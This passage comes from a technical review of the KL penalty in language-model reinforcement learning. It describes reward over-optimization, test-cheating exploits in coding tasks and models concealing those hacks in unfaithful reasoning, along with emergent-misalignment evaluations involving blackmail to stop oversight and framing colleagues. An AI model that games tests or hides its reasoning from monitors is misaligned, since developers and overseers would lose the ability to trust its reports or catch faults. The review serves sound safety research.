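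Offline training showed a similar pattern in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), which trained summarizers on a fixed set of comparisons, scored them with a gold reward model and repeated the runs with three random seeds. Existing methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. The paper's own method avoided this decline, and the paper likens the effect of its penalty to early stopping.

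The objection does not make the penalty safe to remove. Without it, a run that continues past the peak ends with a lower gold score, so an ablation that trains both arms for the same number of steps would show that the penalty protects quality. Comparing the arms at the same distance would show no effect, and both results would be correct. Early stopping also requires knowing where the peak is, and real training has no gold score to show it. Choosing β well requires the same information, so neither method has a clear advantage here.

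### Why image generation gave a different answer

Flow-GRPO's learning curves suggested that the penalty does more than stop training early, since the penalized image model eventually reached the same task score with its image quality intact. This conflicts less than it seems to with the text result, because Gao and colleagues compared arms at equal distance, whereas the image experiment compared them at equal reward. On the text curves, a penalized policy needs less drift to reach a given proxy score. If both policies are past the peak, the one that has drifted less has the higher gold score. Comparing the text arms at equal proxy reward could therefore also favour the penalty.

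The second score also measured different things in the two experiments. The image reward measured composition but not texture or style, so the penalty could preserve texture and style without lowering the reward. In the text experiment, the proxy estimated overall quality by imitating the gold model, so changes that raise one score mostly raise the other until the policy starts to exploit the proxy. This left much less for the penalty to preserve without lowering the reward.

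### Letting the unpenalized arm stop early

Ackermann and colleagues tested the objection more directly by stopping every run early, with or without the penalty, according to its win rate during training. They used Qwen 2.5 models and AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy reward models and judged the final outputs against reference answers. If the penalty were only a way to stop early, the runs with and without it should have performed equally well.

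| Arm | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No restraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalized arm's win rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher. That arm had more attempts because β was tuned, with five values tried for each of the smaller models, but the gap was largest at 3B, where only two were tried. The bigger weakness is that only the 1.5B experiment was run with three seeds, each with a new starting policy and reward model. The penalized arm's win rates in those runs were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, a wider spread than the gap between the arms, and the paper gives no matching figures for the unpenalized arm.

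Gradient regularization is the paper's proposed replacement for the penalty. It maximizes

J(θ) − γ · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength. The second term steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the parameters changes the reward a lot. The reasoning is that true quality should vary smoothly between similar outputs, so a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error in it. To estimate the extra term, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again and takes the difference. The supporting proof assumes continuous outputs, which text is not, and the method could even favour a hack that sits on a flat peak. In practice it beat the KL penalty on all three 1.5B seeds, though by only 1.6 to 3.2 points.

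In one case from the same paper, the penalty clearly prevented a collapse. Policies trained on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, with rewards from either a rule-based check of the answer or a 1.5B language model acting as judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored responses from 1 to 5. Both kinds of run also rewarded correct formatting. The figures are true accuracy on test questions.

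| Arm | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% |

When trained against the judge without the KL penalty, the 1.5B policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, it finished at 55.5%, but the penalty made little difference for the 0.5B policy. In the 0.5B runs, policies exploited the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose sharply. With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's result by 8 points. This fits the argument that the penalty matters more when the scorer is easy to exploit, although the researchers did not tune β here and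 ran the 1.5B policy only once per arm.

### Equal distance and unequal quality

Reference resets, the periodic replacement of the reference policy that ProRL also uses, give further evidence against the idea that distance determines quality. At the optimum, each stage between resets multiplies the previous policy by exp(R/β), so after k stages

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k · R(y)/β )

In theory, training in k stages with penalty β, and resetting the reference policy to the current policy between stages, has the same optimum as a single run with the weaker penalty β/k. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarizing Reddit posts, comparing five stages at β = 0.3 with one run at β = 0.06. Where the theory predicts a match, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β matched the resets at any KL distance. After tuning, a 1-billion-parameter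 Pythia policy won 62.2% of gold-judged comparisons with an ordinary penalty and 78.1% with resets. How a policy is trained evidently affects its quality, even when the proxy reward alone would not have shown the difference.

The distance at which quality collapses can also vary between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs, which needs no reference policy. Pythia policies of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without immediate collapse, while one of 2.8 billion over-optimized badly at similar KL divergences. Well-tuned runs with the KL penalty stayed close to the reference. A distance that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another, although the two GPT-3 policies in the 2022 experiment peaked at similar distances.

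### Discounting unreliable rewards

Another alternative leaves the penalty in place and changes how much each output counts. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that the sign of an output's advantage decides whether training makes it more or less likely. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, training reinforces a bad output. They measure how fragile each sign is by the smallest change to the weights in the reward model's last layer that would flip it:

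Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

A_j is the advantage of output j, h_j is the vector the reward model computes for that output just before the final score, and h̄ is the average of these vectors over the group. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. With ε = 0.1, an output with Δ_j = 0.25 keeps 60% of its advantage, while one with Δ_j = 0.05 has its advantage's sign flipped.

The experiments used the gold-reward design on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm. The gold standard was either an 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano. The table shows gold win rates against reference answers, over three seeds. The baseline is Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty.

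| Task and policy | Before training | KL penalty | KL penalty and sign weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0 ± 5.4% | 60.0 ± 2.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9 ± 3.1% | 66.0 ± 1.9% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6 ± 6.5% | 72.0 ± 4.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9 ± 2.3% | 91.2 ± 0.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9 ± 5.1% | 48.6 ± 2.1% |
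| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3 ± 4.0% | 50.8 ± 3.4% |

Training with the KL penalty made both policies worse on AlpacaFarm. On summaries, the smallest policy's proxy reward kept rising while its gold reward collapsed. One of its summaries of a teenager's dating problem began "talks/ possible dates/ feelings for girl/ situation changed" and scored −8.56 on the gold model, compared with −0.44 for the human reference. At β = 0.01, the policy's average gold reward was −12.7, compared with −8.4 for the arm that also had sign weighting.

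Early stopping would have removed most of that gap. The penalized Pythia 1B runs reached a best win rate of 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while the runs with sign weighting peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. The difference was therefore only 6 points at the peaks, compared with 39 at the end. The new method helped here mainly by keeping the win rate close to its peak. A KL penalty is also supposed to prevent a large decline, but at β = 0.01 it did not.

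The baseline may also have been unusually weak. Ackermann and colleagues had reached 62.2% with a tuned penalty on the same summarization task, using the same model and gold standard. They searched values of β from 0.03 to 0.08. Ono and colleagues tried 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, none of which fall in that range. They also trained the reward model on less than half as many comparisons as Ackermann and colleagues. When they used five times their usual amount, the baseline rose to 63.3% in a single run. Either difference could explain the weak result, so the 39-point gap is poor evidence that a well-chosen penalty fails.

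Sign weighting did not replace the KL penalty in these experiments. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without sign weighting. The search over β for the two smallest policies included zero, but selecting by gold win rate gave a positive value.

### When a small divergence hides a large hack

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) identified a theoretical limit on the KL penalty that no choice of β removes. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In that case, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference approaches zero.

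The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t, raise the total probability of outputs with a reward above t to c/t, and scale down all other outputs slightly. The expected reward rises by about c or more, because a probability of c/t multiplied by a reward of at least t gives at least c. When t is large, the cost is roughly

KL ≈ (c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the KL divergence stays near c. The following figures use this construction with c = 5.

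| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | KL cost if P(U > t) = 1/t³ | KL cost if P(U > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.072 | 4.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00014 | 5.00 |

At t = 1,000 in the heavy-tailed case, 99.5% of outputs still come from almost exactly the old distribution. If true quality is not also heavy-tailed, its average barely changes. The KL divergence is 0.07, so a trainer watching it would conclude that the policy had hardly moved, even though the average proxy reward had risen by more than 5.

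Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and V has no upper limit, the true quality of the penalized optimum grows without bound as β shrinks. Real reward models seem to be closer to this case. The researchers examined two open ones on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one plot was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised expected reward by less than 0.03, which makes it a poor way to exploit the reward model under any penalty. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out rarer and larger errors.

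The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them, and they cannot exist if the reward is bounded. The judge that the maths policies fooled gave bounded scores, from 1 to 5, so heavy tails cannot explain that collapse. They also don't readily explain the falling gold scores of 2022 if those reward models were light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails in practice because the features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make the output worse.

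Even without heavy tails, a policy can adopt a hack with little KL divergence if the reference policy already produces it often. In the earlier coding example, moving all probability onto a hack that started at 1% gave a KL divergence of 4.6. For a hack that starts at 50%, the divergence is only 0.7. *ARMOR* (2026) explains its own penalized runs this way, saying that the policy could collapse onto a few shortcuts already common in the reference while incurring little penalty. Raising β to 0.1 helped briefly before training became unstable again, and at β = 1 the penalty suppressed useful changes along with harmful ones.

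### Stricter training beforehand

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a policy held close to its reference during earlier training is a less safe starting point for reinforcement learning. This is the opposite of what we would expect if staying close to a reference limits hacking. They first trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO has its own β, and higher values hold the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each policy online on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the training reward and exact-answer accuracy as the true reward.

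The measure of hacking compares the proxy reward with the true reward, each relative to its starting value. It sums the gaps over the whole run, counting only those where the proxy is higher. The totals were 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.0 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

The paper proposes that strict DPO (high β) makes a policy's outputs less varied, so later training explores only a narrow region where the three reward models disagree and the optimizer exploits their errors. Disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But output entropy, the measure of variety, was nearly identical across the three policies (0.81 to 0.82), and the strictest policy gained entropy during online training. Its outputs were also closer to the reward models' training data, whereas the paper's introduction and conclusion attribute the problem to outputs outside that data. The supporting proof is also wrong. The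 paper claims that entropy falls as β rises, but the derivation in its appendix gives the opposite result.

The ordering of the totals is weak evidence by itself, because each β had only one run and three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues also made the online penalty proportional to the same β, so the runs differed in both stages of training and the experiment does not show that the first stage caused the result.

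The measure of hacking is also unreliable when a reward starts near zero, because it divides each reward by its starting value plus a constant of about 10⁻⁷, which prevents division by zero. In the arm with the lowest β, the gap reached −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would produce a number of that size, since a later accuracy of 36% divided by the constant is about 3 million. Because the total ignores negative gaps, almost any evaluation with a correct answer would then have counted as free of hacking. That arm's low total may reflect a first evaluation with no correct answers rather than a safer policy.

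## The KL penalty in coding tasks with exploitable tests

In coding tasks, the reward depends on a set of tests. Researchers can check afterwards whether a passing program solves the problem or cheats the tests, so they can count the cheating programs directly, without a gold reward model. In 2026, Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published two reports comparing training runs on such tasks with and without a KL penalty. Most of their models learned to cheat either way. The penalty mainly changed whether a model's written reasoning stated that it was cheating.

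### The Anthropic study

Both reports build on *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They used programming environments with known flaws, taken from Anthropic's real training runs. Models that learned to exploit the flaws also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. This is a case of emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues had found it earlier in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with hidden security holes.

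A model has to know about a flaw to exploit it. MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied that knowledge in two ways. In the prompted setting, the instructions describe the flaws. In the synthetic document fine-tuning setting, the model first trains on invented articles and blog posts that mention them.

The study measured misalignment with six evaluations, two of which matter most here. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes Monitor Disruption as a test of whether a model tries to subvert or disable oversight, and Frame Colleague as a test of whether it tries to frame a human colleague to gain power over company resources. In the Monitor Disruption scenario used in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a company is about to commission a system that can detect misalignment inside the model, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In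 that paper's Frame Colleague scenario, the model assists a trading firm whose board will expand the AI's role if one more human manager turns out to have broken securities rules. Other evaluations ask the model open-ended questions. The overall score is the average rate of misaligned responses across all six.

### Training on tests that a program can cheat

Golechha, Black and Bloom could not inspect Anthropic's training methods, so in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026) they rebuilt the experiment with open models. They took competitive programming problems from the CodeContests collection and dropped any that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one attempt. The models in training solved fewer than 2% of the remaining problems honestly.

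Three cheats worked on every problem. A program could end the test process early with a signal of success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. The system prompt contained a description of the cheats, a request not to use them, and a requirement that the model's reasoning match its output. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and correctly formatted reasoning earned 1. The training algorithm was DAPO with GRPO's KL term added back, with its coefficient β set to 0, 0.005 or 0.02. The models were Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion).

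All four models learned to cheat at most values of β, although one Olmo-32B run later stopped cheating. A wider set of Olmo-32B runs also varied the wording of the hints and included β = 0.1. Lower values of β led to cheating sooner and more consistently, so the penalty did restrain cheating somewhat.

These penalties were far too weak to prevent cheating at the optimum. With a reward gap of 4 and β = 0.02, the formula for the penalized optimum favours a passing output over a failing one by a factor of e^(4/0.02), or e^200. DAPO's advantage normalization shrinks the gap, but when half of a group passes, the gap is still 2 and the factor is e^100, about 10^43. At the optimum, even a hack that the starting model almost never produces would be far more likely than a failing attempt. The result shows that a small β does not stop hacking when honest attempts nearly always fail, but not what a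 much stronger penalty would do.

The cheats were also of a kind that training tends to amplify, according to a small experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026). The researchers trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem, and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. In the starting model, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training with GRPO and no KL penalty, that share fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, but rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer worked on all of them. Because the network uses the same parameters for every problem, being rewarded for a trick on one problem makes it more likely to use the trick on the others, and failing with it makes that less likely.

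A KL penalty can do harm when training would have suppressed the hacks anyway. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, Li and colleagues raised β to 0.3 with a different optimizer. The share of wrong answers among rewarded ones returned to its starting level, and true accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserved the starting model's mix of right and wrong answers, which was worse than the mix produced by training without it.

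### Cheating without saying so

Chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, can help developers catch cheating. If the model writes that it will end the tests early, a person or another model reading the reasoning can flag it. The March experiments suggested that the KL penalty makes such admissions rarer, though the evidence came from a few pairs of runs.

*Preliminary investigation* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, June 2026) repeated the comparison with three random seeds on Olmo-3-32B, changing only the penalty. A language model compared the reasoning with the submitted code and labeled a response unfaithful if only one of them involved hacking. In all three seeds, the penalized runs learned to cheat with less faithful reasoning. Typically the model discussed an honest algorithm and then submitted a cheat. In one seed on Qwen-2.5-32B, the unfaithful share rose from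 about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it.

How researchers detect an admission affects the result. Many of the March plots relied on a search for hacking-related words, which also counts a model that mentions a cheat in order to reject it. The GPT-OSS models had learned to write two reasoning passages in a row, only one of which described the hack. A monitor that read only the other passage would have wrongly classified the model as unfaithful.

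The Qwen result shows that models can hide hacks without any KL penalty. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) give more evidence in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four models with GRPO on similar problems with the same three cheats and no KL penalty, and varied the prompt's wording about cheating. A second checker, which did not use the flawed testing software, confirmed which passing programs were hacks. The table gives the share of confirmed hacks in which the model acknowledged the cheat in its reasoning.

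| Model | Asked to hack | Neutral prompt | Told not to hack | Told that only misaligned AIs hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7% | 97.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0% | 20.3% | 4.3% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3% | 100.0% | 88.6% | 89.9% |

When told not to hack, three of the four models concealed or disguised nearly all their hacks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often described its cheat as a safeguard against cheating, although it still identified the same code as a reward hack when given multiple-choice questions. The AISI prompt also forbade hacking, so Olmo-32B's concealment with a penalty may be more typical than its open admissions without one. Hu and colleagues used a penalty of β = 0.01 in other runs, but those runs also had different prompts and starting models, so they cannot isolate the penalty's effect.

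In the March report, even Olmo-32B hacked without mentioning it in one set of runs that combined synthetic documents with the prompt describing the cheats. Those runs appear to have used no KL penalty (β = 0), like the other runs with synthetic documents. The penalty seems to make concealment more likely in some models that would otherwise mention their hacking, but the prompt or earlier training can have the same effect.

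### How a weak penalty could change the reasoning

At β = 0.02, the KL term made up only about 2–3% of the total loss in the June experiments. It was too small to stop the cheating but still changed the reasoning a great deal, probably because the task reward opposes the penalty on the code but not on the reasoning. A cheat earns 4 points whatever the model writes beforehand, provided the model can produce the cheat without planning it in writing. Open and concealed cheating then earn the same reward, so even a weak pull toward the starting model's usual reasoning can determine which one the model learns.

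Golechha, Black and Bloom favour this explanation, which they call suppression, but they considered three others. The starting model may have a strong tendency to write earnest solutions, which could explain Qwen but not Olmo, whose reasoning stayed faithful without the penalty. The model may have memorized three cheats that work everywhere, so that it no longer needs to reason about them. But the unpenalized Olmo runs could have memorized the same cheats, and they still mentioned them. Finally, the model may work out the cheat internally without writing down the steps. The researchers could not cleanly separate this last explanation from memorization.

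One possible explanation for the suppression comes from a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which separates reward for the output from reward for the reasoning. The two rewards conflict if reasoning that scores well cannot describe the computation needed for a high-scoring output. The framework predicts that training on conflicting rewards produces obfuscated or unfaithful reasoning. The AISI runs gave no explicit reward for the content of the reasoning, but the KL penalty acted as one.

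An exact KL penalty would not always have this effect. Let c be the reasoning and a the code. The divergence splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL( π(c) ‖ π_ref(c) ) + E_c[ KL( π(a | c) ‖ π_ref(a | c) ) ]

The first part penalizes unusual reasoning, and the second penalizes code that is unusual given that reasoning. Announcing a cheat raises the first penalty but may lower the second, because a model that has just planned a cheat is likely to carry it out.

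Suppose the starting model announces a cheat in 0.1% of its responses and follows through in half of those, so 0.05% of its responses are open cheats. If it also cheats in 1% of the responses with ordinary reasoning, only about 5% of its cheats are open. If that rate is 0.01% instead, about 83% of its cheats are open. Every cheat earns the same reward, so the penalized optimum has the same share of open cheats as the starting model at any positive β. An exact penalty would therefore favour concealment only if the starting model's rare cheats were mostly concealed. Researchers could check this by sampling the starting model many times before training and reading the cheats it produces.

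GRPO's penalty is different because it acts on each token separately. It pulls a reasoning token toward the reference policy without crediting it for making the later code less surprising. This could produce concealment even when the starting model usually cheats openly. If so, the AISI result may depend on where the trainer puts the KL term, and subtracting the penalty from the reward, as PPO implementations usually do, could produce a different result. An additional arm trained that way would be useful.

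In the June report, reasoning tokens diverged less from the reference policy in the unfaithful run than in a run that rewarded faithfulness. This fits suppression, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Reasoning that describes a cheat is bound to be unusual for a model that rarely cheated before training, so the same pattern would appear whatever had caused the reasoning to stop mentioning the cheats.

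### Penalizing only the code, or rewarding honesty

Two follow-up arms were designed to restore faithful reasoning without removing the KL penalty entirely. The first applied the penalty only to the output tokens, not to the reasoning, which roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, to about 50%.

If pressure on the reasoning tokens were the whole cause, this arm should have been about as faithful as the arm with no penalty. The remaining half needs another explanation. The model may use the same parameters to write its reasoning and its code, in which case holding the code near the reference would also hold back changes in the reasoning. The remaining half could also be due to chance, since the June report describes no repeat runs for this arm.

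The second arm kept the full penalty and subtracted 0.5 points when the language-model monitor judged a response unfaithful, compared with the 4 points available for passing the tests. The model continued to cheat, but its reasoning became almost 100% faithful and now disclosed the cheating. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar result in code repair, where models could pass the visible tests by storing the expected answers in a table. Several interventions made the reasoning disclose this trick much more often, but the models kept using it, and accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at around 0.32.

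Golechha, Black and Bloom hesitate to recommend the faithfulness reward. The monitor that supplied the reward also measured the result, so a model could learn to satisfy the monitor without becoming more honest. A separate judge, or human readers who had no part in training, would give better evidence.

The paper also says it is unclear how much its finding matters outside the experiment, because the hacks were easy and worked on every problem, and developers of leading models do not disclose whether they use a KL penalty. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always find known exploits in other test environments without writing any reasoning. This shows that cheating without written reasoning is feasible, though these models would not usually choose to cheat there. The paper concludes that a company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning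 should also disclose indirect pressures such as the KL penalty.

### Lower misalignment and less honest reasoning

Models that concealed their hacks showed less misalignment elsewhere. In the June experiments, models that cheated with faithful reasoning scored about three times higher on the misalignment evaluations than those that cheated with unfaithful reasoning. The model trained without a penalty scored this high, and so did the model trained with both the penalty and the faithfulness reward. The penalty itself therefore does not seem to have kept misalignment low.

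The authors suggest that a model that repeatedly reasons its way to cheating may learn a broader lesson than one that produces a memorized trick. This is plausible, but the comparison covers few models, and the smaller Olmo model does not fit the explanation. The March report found substantially more unfaithful reasoning in Olmo-7B at β = 0.02 than at β = 0, with similar rates of hacking, but almost no difference in misalignment. The table shows runs that the report selected for their most egregious behaviour.

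| Model and β | Overall | Betley questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, β = 0 | 4.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo-7B, β = 0.02 | 4.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, β = 0 | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo-32B, β = 0 | 6.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |

The overall score averages six evaluations. The four shown here account for all of it, so the other two must have scored close to zero. Frame Colleague alone accounts for about three quarters of Olmo-7B's score when β = 0. *Shallow Beliefs* uses 100 samples for this evaluation, and at that sample size a rate of 18% has a standard error of about 4 points. The tie in Olmo-7B and differences of a few points between other runs are therefore not very informative. The threefold difference is more substantial, but if the June scores are on the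 same scale, it may be something like 6% against 2%.

The choice of baseline and checkpoint adds to the uncertainty. To estimate how much misalignment came from hacking, the March report compared its runs with models trained on the same problems with the cheats disabled. These baselines used β = 0.02, so a hacking run at β = 0 differs from them in both the KL penalty and the availability of cheats. The researchers also chose most checkpoints by hand, just after hacking peaked. This helps match the runs on hacking, but they may have trained for different lengths of time.

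If the Olmo-32B pattern holds, keeping the KL penalty improves the model's results on misalignment evaluations but makes it less likely to admit cheating in its reasoning. Someone who ran only the misalignment evaluations would conclude that the penalty makes the model safer. Someone who read only the reasoning would probably agree, because they would see fewer admissions of cheating. Finding the harm requires comparing the reasoning with the submitted code. An ablation scored by reward would miss both effects, because the models in every arm learn to pass the tests. Concealed cheating matters more if developers rely on reading the model's reasoning to catch problems, while a broad change in behaviour matters more if the model will work unsupervised on other tasks.

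### Broad misalignment after supervised fine-tuning

A more direct test of whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment comes from Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They wanted protections for companies that let customers fine-tune models through an online service. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so there was no reward to hack. They added the KL divergence from the original model to the usual training loss:

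L = L_imitation + λ · KL(model, original model)

The researchers trained the model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one of four areas: insecure code, or bad legal, medical or security advice. They then asked it general questions to measure broad misalignment, and questions from the training area to check whether it had learned the narrow task. They compared the penalty, at λ = 0.1, with several alternatives. Mixing in 5% harmless examples worked best overall. They selected examples to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than an aligned model did. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

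| Training data | Broad: no defence | Broad: KL penalty | Broad: selected examples | Narrow: no defence | Narrow: KL penalty | Narrow: selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 52.8% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 8.7% | 21.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 35.8% | 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 18.2% |

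The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by 90–92% in all four areas. Qwen2.5-32B showed similar reductions of 86–100%. Each figure comes from a single run, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, but the effect is large and appears in all eight comparisons.

The trainer computed the KL penalty only on the narrow training data, yet the penalty greatly reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions. A KL penalty on one task can evidently protect behaviour on others. It may not protect refusals in the same way during reinforcement learning on maths or code, because the training answers there are not deliberately harmful.

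Some of this protection came from the model learning less from its training data as a whole, since the penalty also reduced misaligned answers in the training area by 31–62%. A developer would want that reduction if the training data were harmful by accident. The selected examples removed at least as much broad misalignment while leaving the narrow behaviour almost intact, but the penalty kept answers more coherent. After training on insecure code, 0.6% of general answers were incoherent with the penalty, compared with 13.1% with the selected examples and 19.0% with no defence.

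The KL penalty interfered with some harmless tasks much more than others. Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic task in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. On the three versions with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached 0–1%. The penalty did not reduce accuracy when the symbols kept their standard meanings. It also did not reduce accuracy on questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. A penalty toward the original model seems to block learning of tasks that contradict what the model already does more than tasks that add to it.

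Kaczér and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment, training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on grade-school maths. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty. With the penalty, final accuracy fell as β increased, from 87.7% at β = 0.1 to 78.3% at β = 0.3 and 61.3% at β = 1, which was below the starting accuracy. The experiment did not measure misalignment, so the 90% reduction applies only to supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples.

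## Refusals after reinforcement learning on maths and code

Maths and coding rewards don't measure how a model handles requests for help with a crime, so any change in its refusals is a side effect. In the best-documented runs, harmful responses became only slightly more common, but the models almost stopped saying "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Most of these runs kept a weak KL penalty, and few researchers have measured refusals with it removed.

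In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence that this kind of training is harmless. They tested six models trained with RLVR on maths or code, and two trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and compared each with the model it started from. They also prove that, under certain conditions, RLVR cannot change safety.

### The covariance bound

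The proof treats a response as a choice among "paths", such as refusing or complying. Each path r has a success rate g(r), which determines its reward, and a safety rate s(r). As in the earlier formula for the penalized optimum, training multiplies each path's reference probability by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales. The average safety on a prompt is then E[s·w]/E[w], with both averages taken over the reference policy. Because E[s·w] equals E[s]·E[w] plus the covariance of s and w, subtracting the original average leaves

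change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Cho and colleagues present this as an upper bound on the size of the change, though their derivation shows that the two sides are equal. If safety and success are statistically independent across the reference policy's paths, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. They argue that a well-designed reward achieves this, for example by giving zero reward outside the target task. The reward for a harmful request is then zero whatever the model does, so w is the same for every path.

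At small values of β, the guarantee holds only if the independence is almost exact. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time, and complying earns 0.1 more on average because the checker gives some credit for any answer in the right format. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy still refuses 87% of the time. At β = 0.001, it multiplies the relative weight on complying by e^100, and refusals practically disappear. For such cases, the paper bounds the change in the safety rate by the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. At β = 0.001 this bound is 4.4, which is uninformative because a safety rate cannot change by more than 1.

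A larger gap is that the theorem treats each prompt separately, whereas maths training can affect refusals only through the parameters that both kinds of prompt share. The theorem explains why a maths reward does not discourage refusals, but whether refusals erode anyway has to be determined from the experiments.

### What the pooled result hides

The test used 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. The largest, I-BeaverTails, supplied 1,000, and the others covered hate speech, polarizing topics, physical danger and general harmful questions. One automatic evaluator scored each response from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another, the HarmBench classifier, labelled each response as harmful or not harmful.

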